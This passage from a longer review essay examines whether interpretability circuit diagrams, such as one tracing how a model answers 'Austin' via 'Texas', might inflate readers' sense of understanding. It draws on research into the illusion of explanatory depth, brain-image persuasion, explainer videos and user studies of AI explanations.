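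Misreading the question is unlikely to account for the whole illusion. Rozenblit and Keil showed participants examples of mechanistic explanations before the first rating, so participants had been told what kind of understanding to consider. Zemla and Corral accept that people who still rate the wrong kind are making a mistake about their own knowledge. Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for natural phenomena such as earthquakes and tides, which have no function that people could confuse with the mechanism. Ratings fell somewhat more for devices, though the difference was not quite statistically significant, and Rozenblit and Keil concluded that confusing function with mechanism plays a small part in the illusion.

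The same ambiguity could spoil a study of circuit diagrams. A person might agree with the statement "I could explain why the model answered Austin" because they know Austin is the capital of Texas, so the question would have to ask about the steps inside the model. Even then, a diagram could change how people interpret the question. People who read only text might rate their grasp of what the model does, while people who see the diagram might rate their grasp of the mechanism and give a lower number, without either group being more accurate.

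### Explaining one thing and doubting another

Psychologists usually say that people lower their ratings of their own understanding because explaining reveals gaps in it. Someone who tries to describe a zipper gets stuck at the slider and realises they don't know how it joins the teeth. If that were the only reason, getting stuck on a zipper shouldn't affect what they think they know about snow.

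Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing can lower people's ratings of how well they understand other things too. In three preregistered online experiments, participants rated their understanding of six things, explained one of them and then re-rated all six. In the first experiment, with 240 people and six mechanical devices, ratings fell both for the device people had explained and for the ones they hadn't. The similarity of the devices made no detectable difference. The third experiment mixed devices with snow, earthquakes, trade with China and legal immigration, and ratings of unexplained items still fell.

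The second and third experiments also had a control group, whose members copied out a paragraph describing a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings fell too. In the second experiment, they fell about half as much as the ratings of people who wrote an explanation, so explaining had an effect of its own. The evidence for this effect is weakest for the item people had explained. In the second experiment, ratings of that item fell further than the control group's with a one-tailed p-value of 0.046, just under the conventional limit of 0.05.

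Meyers and colleagues consider two interpretations. People may hold separate illusions about separate things, and failing to explain one may make them humbler about the rest. Or people may have no special illusion about mechanisms, only a general overconfidence that any failed explanation can reduce. The second interpretation is hard to reconcile with Rozenblit and Keil's finding that ratings for procedures do not fall after people try to explain them.

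An unpublished study by Roeder and Nelson fits neither view well. It found that explaining how to boil an egg can lower people's ratings of how well they understand other things. Most people can explain how to boil an egg, so they probably aren't generalising from a failure to explain it. Perhaps writing any explanation makes people apply a stricter standard to the word "understand". But the study had no group that explained nothing, so some of the drop may come from rating the same thing twice. A later thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, reports six preregistered experiments and a reanalysis of existing data on the same question, in which people again consistently lowered their ratings.

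These results limit what a researcher could conclude from asking readers to explain the Dallas circuit. If readers rated their understanding of the circuit lower afterwards, they might have discovered that they didn't know how "state" contributes to "Texas". But their ratings might also have fallen if they had explained something unrelated, such as a zipper. To find out, the researcher would need to have some people explain something unrelated and others explain nothing.

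### Whether the lower rating is the right one

Regression to the mean is an obvious suspect whenever people answer the same question twice. Suppose a rating consists of a stable opinion plus some random error. If both sets of ratings have the same average μ and the same spread, and the correlation between them is ρ, someone who first gives a rating of x will on average give a second rating of

μ + ρ(x − μ).

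With μ = 4 and ρ = 0.7, people who start at 6 drop to 5.4 on average, and people who start at 2 rise to 2.6. Across the whole group, these changes cancel out. Regression to the mean can therefore lower the average rating only if the researchers pick people or items with high first ratings. Meyers and colleagues assigned the item to be explained at random, so regression can't explain their results.

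Regression to the mean causes more trouble when researchers sort people by how well they do. Shiffrin and colleagues suggest that the illusion of explanatory depth may contribute to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which most non-experts overestimate their abilities at many tasks. They add that regression to the mean produces some of that effect, though how much is disputed. A study that divided readers of a circuit diagram into high and low scorers would have the same problem, because some people in the low group would have had bad luck with the questions and would look more overconfident than they are.

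People also tend to give higher ratings the first time they answer a question about themselves than the second, even if nothing happens in between. A participant who is asked the same question again may also assume that the experimenter thinks the first answer was exaggerated. Meyers and colleagues found a small fall in ratings (d = 0.10) in both of their control groups, but note that control groups in earlier studies usually showed no fall. In one of those studies, on political policies, ratings fell when people explained how a policy works but not when they listed reasons for it. Still, Meyers and colleagues suggest that repeated rating might account for some published effects.

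Even with a control group, participants may pick up hints about what the experimenter wants. People who have just struggled with an explanation may feel they ought to lower their ratings on everything. Meyers and colleagues reply that in the third experiment, people who explained a speedometer, or how snow forms, raised their ratings for that item and lowered the others, which is not what someone following a hint would do. This is some evidence against the objection, but only 119 people in that experiment wrote explanations, and they were divided among six items, so each of these patterns rests on about 20 people. The control group had 145 people, and Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance suggests some people dropped out when they had to explain something. They argue that dropout probably did not create the result, because the effects were smaller in this experiment than in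 the second, where fewer people seem to have dropped out.

Even when explaining causes a person's rating to fall, that doesn't prove the first rating was too high, because the second may be too low. Writing an explanation from memory is hard, and people can know things that they can't easily put into words. A cyclist who writes a poor account of how a bicycle works may still notice at once that the chain is loose. Meyers and colleagues suggest that a person's actual knowledge may lie between the two ratings. Their main finding makes this more plausible, since people who lower their rating for snow after explaining a zipper have learned nothing new about their knowledge of snow.

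People's performance is better evidence than their ratings of themselves. They often fail when asked to explain a device, and the mistakes about bicycles did not depend on self-ratings. People therefore probably overrate their understanding of many mechanisms, but a fall of half a standard deviation in ratings does not show by how much. Researchers would need to compare the ratings with test scores to measure that.

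### Memory, expertise and other people's knowledge

Some people may be more prone to the illusion than others. Gaviria and Corredor asked college students to rate their understanding of events in their country's history and then explain them. While giving their first ratings, some students had to work quickly and remember harder material, such as patterns of dots. If careful thought limits the illusion, distracting people should make it worse.

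The distraction had no direct effect on the size of the illusion among the 255 students in the analysis. Whether people think they ought to understand a topic also made no difference, although the same researchers had earlier found larger illusions for such topics. In later exploratory analyses, students given the harder memory tasks did worse on them, and students who did worse showed a larger illusion. Students who did better on questions that require overriding an intuitive answer showed a smaller illusion, as Gaviria and Corredor had predicted from earlier research. But they had not planned to test the link with memory performance, and students who made less effort might have both remembered less and rated themselves carelessly. The study gives little reason to think that busy readers of a circuit diagram will overrate their understanding more than readers with time to spare.

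Expertise does not reliably protect people from overestimating their understanding. Fisher and Keil (2016), whose results Gaviria and Corredor summarise, found that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from the field they had studied, such as the laws of thermodynamics or object-oriented programming, but not everyday things such as WiFi. A plausible reason is that graduates remember having once understood their subject and don't notice how much they have forgotten. They may also rate themselves higher in their own field to begin with, which leaves more room for their ratings to drop.

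Graduates recalling a degree differ from researchers who work on a problem every day, but Keil (2010) writes in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that formal scientists may not be so different from laypeople, whose understanding is coarse and full of gaps. For interpretability, this raises the worry that a machine-learning engineer who learned how attention works some years ago may look at the Dallas diagram and feel able to fill in what it leaves out. A newspaper reader has no such memory to draw on and may be more aware of not knowing. A study of how people read circuit diagrams would have to include both groups and test them on the same questions.

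Newspaper readers may feel that they understand something because they believe other people do. Sloman and Rabb (2016) found that people rate their own understanding of something higher when told that scientists understand it than when told that scientists do not. Zemla and Corral mention this alongside evidence that internet access has a similar effect. The effect would show up in a calibration gap because it raises people's ratings of their own understanding, whereas Shiffrin and colleagues' warning about misplaced faith in experts concerned what people think others know.

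Readers can infer from a published circuit diagram that somebody has worked out what is going on inside the model. That inference could raise their ratings of their own understanding even if they hardly looked at the diagram, and a sentence announcing that researchers had traced the model's reasoning might raise them just as much. To measure the effect of the diagram itself, an experimenter would have to give the group without it the same information about what the researchers know. Otherwise, the difference in ratings could come from that information.

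## Experiments on brain images, charts and other scientific pictures

Psychologists have tried to separate the effect of a picture from that of the information around it, mostly in research on brain scans. In the 2000s, journalists used coloured brain images to show where the brain supposedly handles love, lying or belief in God, and some scientists feared that the images made weak research look convincing. Later experiments mostly found that brain images do little to persuade people. Words about the brain have a larger effect, though they change people's sense of understanding more than their beliefs.

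### Irrelevant neuroscience in words

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, tested written explanations without pictures. People read descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation, and rated how satisfying the explanation was from −3 to 3. One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation, which was circular, was that people make more mistakes judging what others know than judging what they know themselves.

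Some participants read a version that also attributed the effect to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. This addition gives a location but no reason, and expert neuroscientists agreed that it explained nothing.

The participants were 81 novices, 22 students taking a class in cognitive neuroscience and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. But the novices and the students found circular explanations more satisfying when they contained irrelevant neuroscience, so the class apparently did not protect the students from this effect. The neuroscience did not make circular explanations more satisfying to the experts, and it made good explanations less satisfying to them.

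The result may not be specific to neuroscience. Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* suggests that people may respond to anything that sounds scientific. Eriksson's work gives this some support, as people rated the abstracts of research papers more highly when they contained meaningless mathematics. Length is less likely to explain the result. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) reports a study of 322 people in which longer explanations were more satisfying, but neuroscience added to satisfaction independently of length.

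Another objection is that the neuroscience in such studies may sometimes be relevant. The psychology writer Christian Jarrett made this point about an experiment that used articles on education. The added brain findings came from real studies and agreed with the psychological ones, so readers had some reason to find the articles more credible. The same problem would arise with circuits. People who prefer an account of Haiku that mentions its features may be responding to jargon, or may have noticed that someone has looked inside the model.

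Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect*, repeated the test in two ways. One of them has used the curse-of-knowledge example in a lecture at the University of Göttingen since 2008. Each student reads one of the four versions and rates it from −2 to 2. The average ratings from 887 students were:

| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
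|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Circular | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Irrelevant neuroscience hardly made the circular explanation more satisfying, and it made the good one less so, much as it had for the experts in the original study. But this was a single example, which Väth and colleagues did not analyse statistically, and the results varied a lot from year to year. The pattern became stable only after about 400 students had taken part.

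Their online study was closer to the original. It used 18 findings and had 430 participants, ranging from people without a high-school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Adding neuroscience to explanations raised their ratings among people with little expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise increased. Väth and colleagues found no clear evidence that it raised ratings of circular explanations more than ratings of good ones. However, they had hoped for 1,000 participants and may have had too few to detect such a difference.

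People were also surprisingly bad at telling good explanations from circular ones. On the seven-point scale, good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, and some experts gave circular explanations two or three points. Ratings varied about as much between psychological findings as between good and circular explanations. If even experts sometimes accept a restatement as an explanation, readers of a circuit diagram may well accept the label "say Austin" as one too.

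### Brain images and persuasion

*Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008) tested whether brain images themselves persuade people. In the first experiment, 156 students read three short articles about invented brain-imaging studies. One article concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability, because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. This doesn't follow, because two activities can use the same part of the brain without either improving the other. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph of the same result and one with text alone. They rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning in each article made sense.

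Students rated an article's reasoning higher when it came with a brain image than with a bar graph or no picture. To check whether people were just impressed by complicated pictures, McCabe and Castel then compared the brain image with an equally colourful map of brain activity that looked less like a brain. The brain image again led to higher ratings, but the difference (t = 1.85 with 128 students) reaches the usual level of significance only in a one-tailed test.

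Their third experiment used a real BBC article about detecting lies with brain scans. Students were more likely to agree that brain imaging can work as a lie detector when the article included an image. The effect was 0.40 standard deviations, the largest of the three but still fairly small. The image had no effect on whether students thought the headline, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", was a good summary.

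Other researchers often cited these results, sometimes exaggerating them considerably. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, wanted to build on the results but had trouble reproducing the basic effect, so they repeated the third experiment ten times with the original materials and a total of 1,971 people. In four of the ten experiments, people who saw the image agreed slightly less with the article. Only one experiment, with 68 members of the public, produced a statistically significant difference, and that difference barely reached significance.

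When Michael and colleagues pooled their results with McCabe and Castel's, the brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14). McCabe and Castel had estimated 0.26 points. The pooled effect could be zero, and even the upper estimate is too small to matter much.

Michael and colleagues wondered whether the public had become more sceptical about neuroscience, so they also ran five replications of the experiment on words. The effect held up, with irrelevant neuroscience making bad explanations more satisfying by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (interval 0.23 to 0.57). On a common scale from 0 to 1, the words raised ratings by about 0.07 and the image by about 0.02.

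The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the words were added to explanations that otherwise had no neuroscience, while the image was added to an article already about brain scans. Most of the persuasive effect may have come from the article's text, before readers looked at the picture. The same could be true of a circuit diagram, since it usually appears in a paper full of technical language about the inside of a model.

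Other teams have also had trouble finding an effect of images. Munoz reported for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that Cayce Hook and Martha Farah concluded from their experiments that neuroscience may be especially persuasive, though not necessarily because of the images. In *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*, Racine, Sattler and Escande (2017) gave 2,378 Germans a text about addiction and the brain, a brain image, both or neither, then measured how much free will they attributed to someone with an addiction. The text and images had modest effects, smaller than those associated with participants' own characteristics, such as education.

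The question matters to lawyers because brain scans can serve as evidence about a defendant's mental state. Baker, Schweitzer and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Attention and the Neuroimage Bias*, tracked the eye movements of 73 students as they read about a man with frontal lobe damage who had assaulted his neighbour. Half saw a scan of the damaged brain next to a normal one, and half saw a bar graph of brain activity. The scan had no detectable effect on the verdict or on how severely students thought the man should be punished. However, students who saw the scan rated him more likely to offend again, averaging 6.24 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.44 for those who saw the graph.

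That last difference is hard to interpret because the scan had a large dark area where tissue was missing, which looks permanent, while the graph showed low activity, which might recover. A reader could reasonably draw different conclusions from them. The eye-tracking results also went against the idea that brain images capture people's attention. Students looked at the bar graph more often than at the scan, mainly because they spent more time on its caption.

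### Agreement and the sense of understanding

The failed replications are good evidence that brain images do not persuade people, but they provide little evidence about whether the images make people feel they understand. McCabe and Castel asked participants whether an article's reasoning made sense or its conclusion was right, and Michael and colleagues asked only about the conclusion.

A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, which Väth and colleagues cite, combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 observations from people without expertise in the field. Overall, adding neuroscience in words or pictures raised ratings by 0.25 standard deviations, and studies of words found larger effects than studies of images.

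Bennett and McLaughlin then grouped the studies by what participants were asked. Seeing neuroscience raised ratings by 0.28 standard deviations when people rated how satisfying or good an explanation was, or how well they understood it. The increase was only 0.09 when they rated whether they agreed with a claim or found it convincing. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the neuroscience would give a higher rating than one who didn't about 58 per cent of the time on the first kind of question and 53 per cent on the second.

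This comparison needs some caution because Bennett and McLaughlin thought of it only after looking at the data, and the first category mixes satisfaction with perceived understanding. There are also signs that small studies with null results went unpublished, which would make the average effect too large.

Two studies are more relevant to circuit diagrams than any of the work on persuasion, because they tested people's understanding as well as asking them to rate it. Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014) had people evaluate a flawed study with or without irrelevant neuroscience in the text. The neuroscience did not make the study more convincing or affect people's ability to find the flaw, but it raised their ratings of their own understanding by 0.94 standard deviations. Rhodes and colleagues described this as an illusion of explanatory depth.

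Ikeda and colleagues (2013) similarly found that a brain image raised people's ratings of how well they understood a text (r in the calibration gap) more than a bar graph did, but did not improve their understanding on objective measures (a).

This result is what one would expect if circuit diagrams inflate perceived understanding, and it is the best evidence from brain images that a scientific picture can do so. But it deserves some suspicion, because it comes from a single study and McCabe and Castel's picture effect largely failed to replicate. The experiment is worth repeating with as many people as Michael and colleagues recruited before relying on it.

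### Why people like explanations in terms of parts

Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, discuss several possible reasons for the appeal of neuroscience. People may think of the mind and brain as separate, so they find evidence connecting them surprising and attractive. They may not regard psychology as a real science, so almost any addition seems to improve it. Or they may like reductive explanations in general, which explain something in terms of its smaller parts or more basic processes. Neuroscience would then appeal to them for the same reason chemistry does in an explanation of biology.

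In 2016, the same three researchers had tested whether people have a general taste for reductive explanations. They put six sciences in order: social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. Participants read good or bad explanations of findings in each science, with or without irrelevant language from the next, more fundamental science. Across the sciences, they rated explanations more highly when these included the reductive language. The effect was somewhat stronger when neuroscience appeared in explanations of psychology, so a general taste for reduction probably doesn't fully explain it.

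In the 2018 study, 82 people chose which methods would help scientists answer various questions, such as why people who respond quickly in a word-association task tend to pick words that sound like the original. The options ranged from analysing atomic structure to analysing statistics about whole societies. Most people chose methods from the same science as the question or from the one immediately below it. They seem to want an explanation one level down rather than one based on physics.

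Applied to a language model, this account makes some fairly specific predictions. People should prefer an explanation of Haiku's behaviour that mentions its features to one that mentions only what it said. They should also prefer features to transistors, which are too many levels down. And the preference should survive when the lower-level language explains nothing. Consider two explanations of why Haiku answered "Austin":

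- Haiku tends to complete this sentence with "Austin".
- Features that promote the word "Austin" were active inside Haiku.

The second sounds more informative, but without the earlier steps it is close to a restatement of the first in terms of parts. Weisberg and colleagues used the same trick in their materials, for example replacing a phrase about how people process faces with one about how a face area in the brain responds to faces.

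Nobody seems to have run this experiment on explanations of AI, and the result could help decide between the proposed causes of neuroscience's appeal. Most people know that a chatbot runs on a computer, so they are less likely to be surprised that its behaviour has a physical basis. If neuroscience appeals to people because they think of the mind and brain as separate, descriptions of a network's features should appeal to them less, but if they simply like explanations in terms of parts, the appeal should remain.

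Readers would not always be wrong to prefer an explanation that refers to parts. The explanation that goes from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" lets them predict what would happen if someone changed the middle step, which a description of Haiku's behaviour alone does not. Reductive language is a problem when it makes an explanation equally convincing without helping readers make any such prediction.

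### Charts, photographs and videos

Research on charts has followed much the same course as research on brain images. Tal and Wansink (2016) reported that adding a trivial graph to medical information made it more persuasive, but Dragicevic and Jansen (2018) failed to replicate the result. These findings seem to give only weak reason to expect a circuit diagram to persuade people by looking scientific.

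There is stronger evidence that ordinary photographs make claims more believable. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an experiment by Newman and colleagues in which people judged trivia statements, such as the claim that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. Some statements came with a photograph of their subject. People judged those statements true more often, even though a photograph of a macadamia nut doesn't help them decide whether the claim is true. Researchers have replicated this result several times.

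A photograph of a nut can help make a claim seem true, while a picture of a brain does not. Michael and colleagues, including Newman, speculate that the difference lies in what people already know. A familiar picture brings related ideas to mind easily, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Someone who doesn't know where the frontal lobes are, or how a brain scanner works, may get no more from a brain image than from an ink blot. This would explain both results.

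Cardwell and colleagues (2017) extended the work on photographs from truth to understanding, and found that uninformative photographs can raise people's perceived knowledge of complicated processes. This is closer to the concern about circuit diagrams because it concerns how well people think they know how something works. It also seems to conflict with Zemla and Corral's finding that people gave lower ratings when they saw a device's parts. Both findings can be true if people feel knowledgeable when they easily recognise a picture, but notice what they don't know when it is full of unfamiliar parts.

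Unlike brain scans and photographs of nuts, diagrams that explain something can teach. Michael and colleagues cite work by Mayer and Gallini showing that people understand and remember an account of a bicycle pump better when pictures clarify how it works. Serra and Dunlosky (2010) concluded that people judge how well they have understood a text partly by relying on a belief that diagrams help them learn. That belief is often correct, but someone who relies on it may think they have learned from a diagram they have barely studied.

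Jaeger and Wiley (2014) also suggested that images may lead learners to confuse how capable they feel with how much they have understood. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) quote this suggestion in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, where they study what happens when an explanation is easy to follow but wrong.

They had noticed that popular physics videos sometimes teach common mistakes. One German video gives the impression that a moving car contains force, as if force were a fuel that the car uses up. In Newtonian physics, a force acts on an object and accelerates it, and an object moving at constant velocity needs no net force. The video had nearly 600,000 views and about 49 likes for every dislike, and one viewer wrote that it was much better than their teacher's explanation.

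Kulgemeyer and Wittwer made two videos about force that were similar in length and clarity. One was correct, and the other taught that objects store force and need it to keep moving. They randomly assigned 149 learners, most of whom knew little physics, to watch one or the other. The researchers expected the incorrect video to leave learners more convinced that they understood force, because its mistakes fit everyday experience, such as a bicycle stopping after the rider stops pedalling.

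The two groups were equally confident that they had understood, so their confidence did not indicate whether the video they saw was correct. But the group that saw the incorrect video had more misconceptions and less correct knowledge, which accounted for all of the difference in their calibration gap.

Both groups watched a video, so the study cannot show whether moving pictures contributed to the learners' confidence. It also tested people who had little chance of noticing the mistakes. Most readers of a circuit diagram would struggle to notice mistakes too, since they have no independent knowledge of how Haiku works.

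### From brain scans to circuit diagrams

The brain images in these experiments repeated information in the text. McCabe and Castel designed them that way so that any effect would have to come from the form of the picture. Readers can usually learn more from a circuit diagram, because they can follow its arrows to predict the effect of suppressing a box. Research on decorative images is therefore no reason to expect circuit diagrams to leave readers' test scores unchanged. The work on bicycle pumps suggests that scores could rise, and the question is whether readers' ratings of their own understanding would rise more.

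The brain-image replications make it less likely that a circuit diagram persuades people merely by looking scientific. But they provide little evidence that a diagram doesn't inflate people's sense of understanding, because they used pictures that most readers probably couldn't interpret. The boxes in the Dallas diagram contain familiar words, and nearly everyone can connect Dallas with Texas. If Michael and colleagues are right about why photographs work, the published diagram should feel easier to understand than a brain scan, though much of that ease would come from knowing geography.

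The research on words applies more directly, but it complicates the case against diagrams. An article about a circuit is full of reductive language whether or not it includes a picture. If that language makes readers feel they understand, an experiment that only adds or removes the diagram would not detect this effect, because both groups read the same words. The experiment needs a third group, who read only about what the model does. It might show that writing about features inflates people's sense of understanding and that drawing them adds little.

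Expertise may protect some readers. Experts resisted irrelevant neuroscience in the original study, and Väth and colleagues found that its appeal declined as expertise rose. But Bennett and McLaughlin report that this protection seems limited to people's own fields, because scientists from other disciplines show the effect. An interpretability researcher might spot a box that explains nothing, while a neuroscientist or a software engineer might miss it. Even for the researcher, the task is harder than it was in the experiments, because the material added there was irrelevant by design and few boxes in a real circuit diagram are so obviously useless.

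Readers' existing opinions about AI probably matter too. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, gave people a newspaper article about an invented brain-scan study of whether the death penalty deters crime. Half read that it does and half that it doesn't, with the same method described in both versions. People rated the neuroscience as better when the result agreed with their own view. A second experiment, on abortion, had the same result.

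People may react to the Dallas diagram in similar ways, because they disagree strongly about whether language models reason. Someone who thinks they do may accept the route through Texas as proof. A sceptic who thinks they only repeat associations may look for what the diagram leaves out, and so be more likely to learn about the direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" without being any better at reading diagrams. An experimenter should therefore ask people whether they think language models reason before showing them anything.

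Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's result is probably the most useful for judging the effect of a wrong circuit diagram. A mistaken diagram can be as clear as a correct one, and someone who cannot check it against the model has little reason to feel less sure. The scrambled diagram would test this, but the scrambling would need care. If random sorting put "Texas" features in a box called "say a capital", the label would still make sense and most readers would notice nothing. If it also rearranged the arrows so that "Austin" led to "Dallas", readers could reject the diagram using what they know about cities, and the experimenter would learn little about whether they understood Haiku.

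## User studies of explanations for AI decisions

Like the learners who watched the incorrect video about force, people who use AI systems often get a clear explanation that they can't easily check. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable to people, have run many experiments on how such explanations affect readers. Most tested lists of the inputs that influenced a decision, or reasons that a language model gave for its own answer. These differ from circuit diagrams, but they are more similar to them than the materials used in experiments on zippers and brain scans. Some of the studies also compare people's confidence with their performance.

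### Early studies of perceived understanding

Many explanations divide a prediction among the inputs that led to it. Researchers call this feature importance, although the "features" are inputs such as a person's income, and not directions inside a network. SHAP, a widely used method, writes the prediction as a sum,

f = b + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ,

where b is the model's average prediction and φᵢ is the amount SHAP credits to input i. Suppose a bank's model gives applicants an average chance of 70 per cent of repaying a loan. If SHAP credits +10 points to one applicant's salary and −25 to her debts, the prediction for her is 55 per cent (the numbers are invented). Anyone can follow this sum. But the amounts apply only to her, and they don't show what the model would predict if she earned twice as much. An attribution graph for a single prompt has the same limit.

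*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik et al., 2021) tested whether such explanations produce an illusion of explanatory depth. Participants saw SHAP explanations and then applied what they had understood. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) reports that applying their understanding consistently lowered people's ratings of it. As with the lower ratings for zippers and snow, some of the drop may be due to people using a stricter standard.

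Technical training does not seem to keep people from overtrusting explanations. Kaur and colleagues (2020) watched data scientists use interpretability plots and found that they trusted the plots too much. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without a background in AI, and both groups placed unwarranted faith in explanations that consisted of numbers, according to *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026). Eiband and colleagues (2019) reported that people could trust explanations with no information in them about as much as real ones.

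Rong and colleagues surveyed 97 papers with user studies, which lets us check whether perceived and measured understanding rise together. Among papers that compared explanations with no explanation, they list eight where explanations raised perceived understanding and three where they didn't. For measured understanding, they list eight papers with positive results and seven with null, mixed or negative results. Four papers appear in both groups because their results depended on the type of explanation or data. About half of the studies of trust found that explanations increased it.

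Explanations raise people's ratings of their own understanding more reliably than they raise test scores. This is what we would expect if explanations inflate perceived understanding, but the evidence is a count of papers, which is a crude measure. Many of the papers measured only ratings or only scores, and the count gives a small study that found no significant effect the same weight as a large study that found a big effect.

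### Accepting wrong answers

Explanations can do practical harm by leading people to accept answers they should have rejected. Experimenters measure over-reliance as the share of a system's wrong answers that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that people reject. They usually need both measures, because someone who rejects every answer has no over-reliance.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), more than 1,500 people classified texts or answered questions with help from an AI system, which in some conditions highlighted the words behind its answer. The main finding, as summarised in *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker et al., 2024), was that explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations whether or not these were correct.

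A researcher could easily mistake this effect for an improvement. Suppose an explanation makes people accept both right and wrong answers 10 percentage points more often. The table uses invented figures to show how often they would then make a good decision, which means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 75% | 85% |
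| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 50% |
| Good decisions if the system is right 80% of the time | 72% | 78% |
| Good decisions if it is right 50% of the time | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Good decisions if it is right 30% of the time | 64.5% | 60.5% |

The explanation appears to help when the system is accurate and to do harm when it is poor, even though people are equally able to tell right answers from wrong ones in both cases. Experiments that report only how often people made good decisions may therefore disagree simply because some used more accurate systems than others.

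Over-reliance also doesn't show that people think they understand a system, since they may accept an answer because checking it is tedious. Sieker and colleagues came closer to measuring perceived understanding by asking people what they thought a system could do. They used AI systems that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers. They gave the systems some of the pictures in grayscale without telling participants, who always saw the colour version. One picture showed green grass and trees, and the question was what season it was. A system answered "summer" when given the colour version, but "fall" when given the grayscale one, explaining that the trees were green and the grass was dry.

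The researchers kept only questions that a system answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in grey, so that the missing colour was the likely cause of each mistake. Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 saw the same answers with explanations. Each person rated 32 answers on five-point scales. If explanations reveal a system's limitations, the second group should have noticed that the system couldn't see colour.

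The explanations instead raised people's ratings of the systems. For the wrong answers, people who saw no explanation rated the systems' ability to recognise colours at about 1.7 on average, while people who saw explanations rated it at about 2.2. Ratings of overall competence and of how the systems handled shapes, materials and whole scenes rose too.

"Illusion" is too strong for some of these results. Even with explanations, people rated the systems' overall competence at only about 2 out of 5 when the answers were wrong. The rating for shapes rose from about 2.2 to 2.8, which may have made it more accurate, because a grey picture still shows shapes. The explanations also slightly widened the gap between the ratings for colour and the other abilities, so they may have helped people a little to locate the fault.

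The higher rating for colour was clearly a mistake, but an understandable one. The systems had guessed plausible colours from context, such as green for trees. Someone who reads that the trees are green and sees green trees in the picture has good reason to think the system detected the colour. A circuit diagram with a plausible but wrong label could mislead a careful reader in the same way.

### More confidence, little more accuracy

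*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* by Hong and Roth (2026) comes closest of these experiments to measuring the calibration gap. It tests simulatability. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and the answer given by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. They then predicted GPT-4's answer to an altered question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the altered one whether it could outrun a sports car. In the first phase, the volunteers saw only GPT-4's original answer, and in the second they also saw its explanation of that answer.

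With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the confidence ratings are 0.553 and 0.845, so the calibration gap (confidence minus accuracy) went from −0.06 to +0.21.

Guessing gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right, so the lowest confidence rating should arguably count as 0.5 instead of 0. On that scale, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from +0.16 to +0.29, an increase less than half as large as on the original scale. Confidence still rises about seven times as much as accuracy.

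A bigger problem is that every volunteer did the phase without explanations first, so some of the extra confidence may have come from practice or from seeing the questions again. A control group that repeated the task without explanations would have shown how much. The sample is also small. Hong and Roth tested 100 questions of each of seven types, so the improvement in accuracy is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance.

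Hong and Roth are more positive, concluding that explanations help people predict what a model will do and that the benefit depends on the question. Accuracy rose from 76 to 82 per cent when the altered question included extra relevant facts, but hardly changed when a language model had written the altered question. The volunteers' comments suggest this is because they did well when an explanation contained a rule that also applied to the new question, and badly when the new question changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention. Some explanations misled people. One volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and inferred that the model would consider police work dangerous, although the comparison didn't establish how the model would answer.

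This reading fits the rise in the calibration gap, because explanations can help with some questions and still make people too confident overall. The volunteers apparently had trouble telling which questions an explanation would help with. Readers of the Dallas diagram could have the same trouble. The diagram should help them predict the answer when Oakland replaces Dallas, but not when the prompt asks for the largest city in the state.

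Hong and Roth also had language models make predictions of this kind. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, far more than for the volunteers. On the questions that people had answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 50 per cent by chance. Researchers therefore can't rely on a language model as a substitute for people when studying how people understand a circuit diagram.

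In a larger and better-designed study, Truss and colleagues found that perceived understanding rose, but they did not measure accuracy. They showed 128 people seven explanation plots, including SHAP plots and heatmaps, with and without a description written by a language model. About half the participants saw the descriptions first. On five-point scales, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the descriptions, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier sample of 63 people, who read descriptions by a different model, gave similar results.

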